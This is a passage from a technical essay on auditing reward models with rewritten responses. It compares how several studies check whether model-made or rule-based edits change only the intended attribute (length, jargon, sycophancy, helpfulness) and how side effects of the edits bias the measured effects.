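Seven of the eight published helpfulness examples start from a helpful response. For these seven, the average effect is 0.038 when estimated from one rewrite and almost exactly zero when estimated with RATE, although Reber and colleagues expect helpfulness to raise the reward. Seven responses are weak evidence about the full dataset, but they show how RATE can estimate a real effect as zero. Neither of the RATE tests in which the correct answer is zero could reveal this error.

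Part of the problem is that GPT-4o didn't see the prompt. For example, the dataset counts the response "Horse racing" as helpful, and it may well have been the right answer to a question. The supposedly unhelpful version is a full sentence explaining what horse racing is. Reber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and add that models with safety training are reluctant to make a text unhelpful.

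Better rewriters should lose less of the original text. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, had 19 models make complex edits to professional documents and then undo them. After one round trip, GPT-4o's documents scored 45.6 out of 100 for similarity to the originals, compared with 94 to 97 for the three best models. The documents were thousands of tokens long, so GPT-4o probably does better on a film review. A high score doesn't prove that the first edit was good, since a model that changes nothing gets a perfect score, so Laban and colleagues had to check separately that the models were attempting the edits.

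Reber and colleagues concede that there is no ground truth for the quality of a rewrite, but say that inspecting the rewrites is usually enough. They recommend reading a sample, improving the instructions and trying again. Doing this showed them that GPT-4o often answered a question instead of rewriting it. They also found that sentiment makes little sense for some texts. For example, a question about folding clothes so that they are "always the same size" was rewritten to ask about making them "annoyingly the same size".

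Reading a sample of rewrites works well for checking whether the target changed. A reader needs only a few minutes to find the vowels that stayed in place and the medical information that disappeared. But Reber and colleagues say that inspection is less effective for off-target changes, which bias RATE if they depend on the direction of the rewrite. A reader might notice that GPT-4o adds bullet points, but would struggle to judge whether it adds slightly more of them to long answers than to short ones, or how much the difference affects the reward.

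## How reward model audits check rewrites without human-written references

Reber and colleagues checked RATE's rewrites mainly by reading samples. Other researchers who rewrite responses to study or correct reward models have tried more systematic checks. Some ask people which version is better, some have a language model grade the edits, and others use fixed rules or look for side effects that many rewrites share. None of these checks compares a rewrite with the response a person would have written.

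### People judge the responses, not the edits

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested reward models for bias towards five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy (agreeing too readily with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions, rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote that version to reduce it again. As in RATE, they compared the two rewrites, but here GPT-4o could see the question as well as the answer.

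Three people read each pair and chose the better answer or called it a tie. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how often reward models preferred the exaggerated version and how often the models' choices differed from the human majority. Overall, they differed in 39.4% of comparisons. The table shows the results for four open reward models. The last column is calculated from the published agreement rates, which leave out ties and three-way splits.

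| Exaggerated feature | Reward models prefer it | People prefer it | Pairs with a unanimous human vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60% | 34% | 14 of 89 |
| Structure | 90% | about the same | 40 of 95 |
| Jargon | 48% | 21% | 29 of 91 |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 19 of 85 |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 56 of 98 |

The reward models disagreed with people most often on jargon and vagueness, in over 50% of pairs. If the models' choices on the jargon pairs were unrelated to people's, the rates in the table would produce disagreement in about 49% of pairs. The models therefore predicted which of two answers people would prefer no better than chance when the answers differed in jargon.

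The human votes are an unreliable reference for length and sycophancy. If three people vote at random, they agree unanimously in 25% of the decided pairs, or in 14% if they choose "tie" as often as either answer. The actual figures were 16% for length and 22% for sycophancy. Part of the disagreement on these pairs must therefore come from noise in the votes. The overall preference rates are more reliable and show people usually preferred the shorter answer. Agreement was highest for vagueness, but the three voters on those pairs had helped write the paper and knew what it was testing.

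These votes test whether a model's preference is justified by showing whether people share it, but they don't test whether the rewrite changed only the intended feature. Suppose GPT-4o makes a factual mistake while adding jargon. People may notice the mistake and choose the plain version, while a reward model doesn't detect it. The audit would count this as a bias towards jargon, although the model's real weakness is in detecting errors. If GPT-4o instead corrected a mistake while adding jargon, people and the model might both prefer the new version, and a real bias could go unnoticed.

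The prompts make such changes likely. Only the length and structure prompts tell GPT-4o to change nothing else. The vagueness prompts ask it to cover a wider range of topics and then to go deeper into one of them, so the two versions necessarily differ in content, and a second rewrite can't cancel that difference. In the published example, the vague answer is a series of labelled points, while the specific one is continuous prose. Since these reward models strongly favor structured answers, they may have rewarded the layout rather than the vagueness.

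The published prompt for reversing the structure rewrite has exactly the same wording as the sycophancy prompt, an instruction to remove agreeable language. This is probably a copying error in the appendix. If GPT-4o did receive that prompt, both answers in a structure pair could be well structured, and the 90% figure would need a different explanation.

### Language models grade the edits

In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models grade the quality of the edits directly. They trained a language model to suggest which behaviour led a reward model to score one response above another, for example answering the question before giving any background. To test a suggestion, another model added the behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The suggestion passed if the reward rose after the addition and fell after the removal.

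GPT-5-mini made the edits for 50 response pairs in three ways. In the direct method, it was just asked to add or remove the behaviour. In the guided method, it first checked that the behaviour was present in one response and missing from the other, then marked the phrases to edit. In the random method, it made an edit with no target. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4.1-mini graded the results from 1, for an edit that failed or changed too much, to 10, for a minimal edit that achieved its goal.

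| Method | Adding, graded by GPT-5-mini | Adding, graded by GPT-4.1-mini | Removing, graded by GPT-5-mini | Removing, graded by GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided | 9.60 | 9.49 | 9.32 | 9.19 |
| Direct | 9.38 | 9.44 | 7.97 | 8.43 |
| Random | 3.17 | 3.33 | 1.82 | 4.21 |

These scores show that the judges can tell a targeted edit from a random one. They also suggest that removing a behaviour is harder than adding it, and that guidance helps with removal. The absolute values are less informative, because the two judges scored random removals so differently (1.8 and 4.2). The judges are also not very independent, since one of them wrote the edits and the other comes from the same company. Nguyen and colleagues had already found that GPT-4 rated its own edits too generously.

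A more basic problem is that one number covers both whether the target changed and how well everything else survived. A small edit can score highly and still change something that matters to the reward model. He and colleagues publish three examples from this evaluation, and in all three, adding the behaviour also changed something else:

- One edit was supposed to clarify where the information came from. It turned "FM system" into "According to the statement, FM systems", which also corrected the singular to a plural. The reward rose by 1.2.
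- Another edit was supposed to put the answer first in a response to the question of why cattle can fly. The original contradicted itself about whether cattle have wings. The edit added "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, so the response now contained a clear correct answer, and the reward rose by 2.7.
- The third edit was supposed to invite the user to say which type of wave they meant. The new question replaced an irrelevant one about water waves on the moon. The reward rose by 2.5.

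The third example also includes the opposite edit, where removing a similar invitation from a better response lowered the reward by only 0.3. The invitation may raise the reward more in a bad response, but much of the 2.5-point change could also come from losing the question about the moon. The published examples have no individual scores, but most of the guided edits received a 9 or 10.

Testing a suggestion in both directions offers some protection against an editor that polishes every response, because polishing would raise the reward in both cases and the removal test would tend to fail. But an editor that improves a response when adding the behaviour and damages it when removing the behaviour would pass both tests, whatever the behaviour was. The tests also measure only the direction of the change in reward, not its size. If edits moved rewards up or down at random, a quarter of suggestions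 would pass both tests. In the best result for the reward model FsfairX, 48% passed, which is evidence that many of the suggestions capture something real.

### Fixed rules and shared side effects

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses simple rules instead of a language model to write a plainer version of the preferred response. The rules remove headings and bullets, cut repetition, shorten the text or replace confident phrases with neutral ones. During the training of a reward model, the method compares the model's rewards for the original and plainer versions. If the edit changes the preferred response's lead over the rejected one, the training example gets less weight.

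To be accepted, an edited response must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original, or 85% for mathematics and 75% for code. Edits to mathematics and code must also keep every number from the original. If no edit passes, the training example keeps its full weight.

Rules like these can't improve a response's prose unnoticed, as GPT-4o does, and anyone can read them to see what they change. But the number of shared words is a poor measure of shared meaning. Deleting "not" from "You should not mix bleach and ammonia, because the mixture gives off a toxic gas" reverses the advice but leaves 14 of the 15 words, which would pass even the threshold for mathematics. In an ordinary chat response, an edit could also drop the number from a medicine's dosage, since numbers are protected only in mathematics and code. The rules don't aim to make such changes, but the checks would not catch them.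 Liu and colleagues acknowledge that edits may occasionally alter useful information or leave the targeted feature in place.

A bad edit can make the method punish a reward model for being right. In simplified form, the weight of a training example is

$$w = \max(0.1,\; 1 - s)$$

where *s* is the average change in the preferred response's lead, plus a penalty if the rejected response overtakes it. Suppose an edit removes an important safety warning and the lead shrinks by 0.6. A good reward model should react this way, but the example's weight falls to 0.4 as if the model had relied on a superficial feature.

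*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu) adjusts the last layer of an already trained reward model so that its scores depend less on attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. To learn which changes in the model's internal activity correspond to each attribute, the researchers use natural pairs of responses, for which they measure the attribute directly, and controlled rewrites that increase or decrease it.

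They expect the rewrites to have side effects. The change that a rewrite causes in the model's internal activity can be thought of as a sum:

$$\text{change} = \text{attribute} + \text{shared side effects} + \text{side effects of this type of rewrite}$$

BiasReducer reserves a separate coordinate for side effects that all rewrites share, such as cleaner spelling, so that they aren't counted as an attribute. For verbosity and emojis, it also subtracts the change caused by a matched control rewrite.

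The last term is harder to remove. Suppose lengthening a response usually means adding examples, while other rewrites don't add any. BiasReducer would treat the examples as part of length because the other rewrites don't share them. One of its checks tests whether lengthening and shortening cause roughly opposite changes, which they would here because shortening removes examples. Another check compares the rewrites with natural differences between responses. But longer natural responses also tend to contain more examples, so the two can agree even though the rewrites change more than length.

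One of the project's experiments provides some independent evidence about the rewrites. Liu and colleagues trained a version that learned the direction of each attribute from natural responses instead of the rewrites. Its internal measure still moved in the expected direction for 72% to 80% of the rewrites, depending on the reward model, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The rewrites therefore tend to change the intended attribute or something closely related to it. The full version, which had been trained to move in the expected direction on the rewrites, did so for 99% to 100% of them.

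### Better reward models are weak evidence of clean edits

All four projects also use their rewrites to improve reward models. The projects' own comparisons show that much of the improvement can come from sources other than the quality of the rewrites, so better results on independent tests don't prove that the rewrites were good.

BiasReducer's full version raised average accuracy on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Without the training signal that tied each attribute to its rewrites, it still gained 6.6, 14.7 and 5.8 points, or about four fifths as much. A study by He and colleagues used rewrites to make the reward model RM-Mistral-7B more resistant to superficial features. Its accuracy on a benchmark of this resistance rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data, without the targeted rewrites, raised it to 76.2%, which is about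 70% of that gain.

Bharadwaj and colleagues reduced the average disagreement between reward models and people from 39.4% to 32.5%. However, they measured this on pairs that GPT-4o had produced with prompts similar to those used for the training data. If adding jargon always caused the same side effect, the reward models could have learned to penalise the side effect and still improved on the test. Even flawed edits can also be useful for training, as the *CORE* edits showed.

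### A human audit of edits to classifier inputs

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of text classifiers, comes closest to a human check of the edits themselves. It searches for superficial patterns that a classifier may rely on, such as negation words in inference pairs. GPT-4o edits a text to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. A short program checks that the pattern is gone, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, judges whether the label is still correct. Rejected edits go back to GPT-4o with feedback.

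In a human audit of 100 edits that had passed both checks, 94 had kept the correct label. With a sample of this size, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 12%. Even 6% may sound harmless, but a few bad edits can have a large influence on an average. Let *e* be the share of bad edits, *d* the average change in output they cause, and *τ* the average effect in the good edits. Then

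$$\text{measured effect} = (1-e)\,\tau + e\,d$$

Suppose a classifier ignores negation words, so *τ* = 0. In 6% of the edits, removing the negation also turns a real contradiction into something else, and the classifier correctly lowers its probability of "contradiction" by 70 percentage points. The measured effect is then 0.06 × (−70) = −4.2 points. UNMASK counts a pattern as exploited if removing it lowers the probability by more than 3 points and the drop is statistically significant. With 100 edits, the standard error here would be about 1.7 points, so the drop would be significant and UNMASK would wrongly count negation as exploited.

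The next table applies the same invented failure rate and 70-point drop to four effects that Ravuru and Srivastava measured for BERT.

| Pattern removed | Measured change, points | Change after the invented correction, points |
|---|---|---|
| More than two words shared by the two sentences | −15.0 | −11.5 |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | −11.1 | −7.3 |
| Negation words in the second sentence | −7.9 | −3.9 |
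| "There", "is" or similar in the first sentence, "no" or "none" in the second | −6.8 | −2.8 |

The large effects would remain at such an error rate, but the smallest would fall below the 3-point threshold. The errors probably do less damage than this. Ravuru and Srivastava tested RoBERTa with the same procedure and found an effect of less than 3 points for the last pattern in the table. If many edits had changed the correct label, RoBERTa should have shown a larger effect too. Removing sentiment words from film reviews also changed BERT's output by less than one point on average. These results work like negative controls and are better evidence of the size of the error than the audit's pass rate.

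Reward models are more exposed to this problem because a reward has no fixed upper limit and one bad edit can change it by several points. Suppose an attribute has no effect, but 4% of the rewrites also correct a wrong answer and gain 5 points each. The measured average effect would be 0.20 points. The preference rate, which is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rewrite higher, is much less sensitive because 4% of the pairs can shift it by at most 4 percentage points. Bharadwaj and colleagues report preference rates, but these don't show how strong a preference is.

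An edit that keeps the label can still change other properties of the text. Ravuru and Srivastava note that no edit can hold all of them fixed, and that GPT-4o often removes several patterns at once. Checking the label works for a pair of sentences that has a correct label, but not for most chatbot responses, because an answer to an open-ended question has no such label. Ravuru and Srivastava also searched for patterns in RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models, but they did not edit those responses or test a reward model on them.

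### What human-edited responses would add

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* uses rewrites by GPT-4o, *RewardExplainer* uses rewrites by GPT-5-mini, and *DynaCF* uses rule-based edits. None of them has human-written versions against which to measure the errors in these edits. CEBaB has human edits, but its restaurant reviews are a weak substitute for chatbot responses.

The restaurant reviews are often only a few sentences long, and an editor can make the food sound bad by changing one adjective. The responses that reward models score may run to several hundred words, with later paragraphs that depend on earlier ones. Reviews also lack many of the features that reward models are suspected of favouring, such as headings, numbered steps and agreement with the user. A rewriter that can change a review's comments on the food without changing those on the service may still add facts when it lengthens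 an explanation.

Editing a response also takes knowledge of its subject. Most people can tell whether a review still praises the waiter, but it is much harder to tell whether an explanation of a medical test means the same thing without its technical terms. Bharadwaj and colleagues judged the vagueness pairs themselves because many of the questions required specialist knowledge.

Audits can avoid editing altogether by comparing natural responses. For a benchmark called Arena-StyleConflict, the BiasReducer researchers selected 1,000 pairs in which a person had preferred the shorter response, and the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. The five reward models they tested agreed with the person in only 20% to 51% of these pairs. That suggests that most of these models favour length or formatting too much, but the responses also differ in content. The selection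 also exaggerates the problem, because if longer responses are usually better, the pairs in which a person chose the shorter one will include an unusual number of human mistakes.

A human reference for reward models would need responses that people had edited to change one attribute at a time. Having two people edit each response would show how much the result depends on the editor, and other people could check whether the facts, tone and formatting had stayed the same. For length, the editors would need a target such as "50% longer". Comparing their edits with model rewrites of the same responses would show where people and models differ on average, but would not reveal habits they share.

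Such a reference would be easiest to build for attributes that an editor can change without affecting the content. He and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy." Changing "can" to "should" makes it more assertive and does little else. To make the sentence sound carefully calibrated, their example adds "roughly 80–90% confidence", which also makes a new claim, since that figure appears nowhere in the user's question.

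Helpfulness is even harder to isolate because it depends on whether a response is correct, complete and relevant to the question, so an editor can't make a response less helpful while leaving all of these unchanged. One editor might remove a key step from a set of instructions, while another might keep every step but make the explanation harder to follow. Both edits would meet the request, but a reward model could reasonably lower its score by very different amounts. A reference would therefore have to specify what makes the edited response less helpful before anyone could tell whether a model's rewrite measured the right effect.
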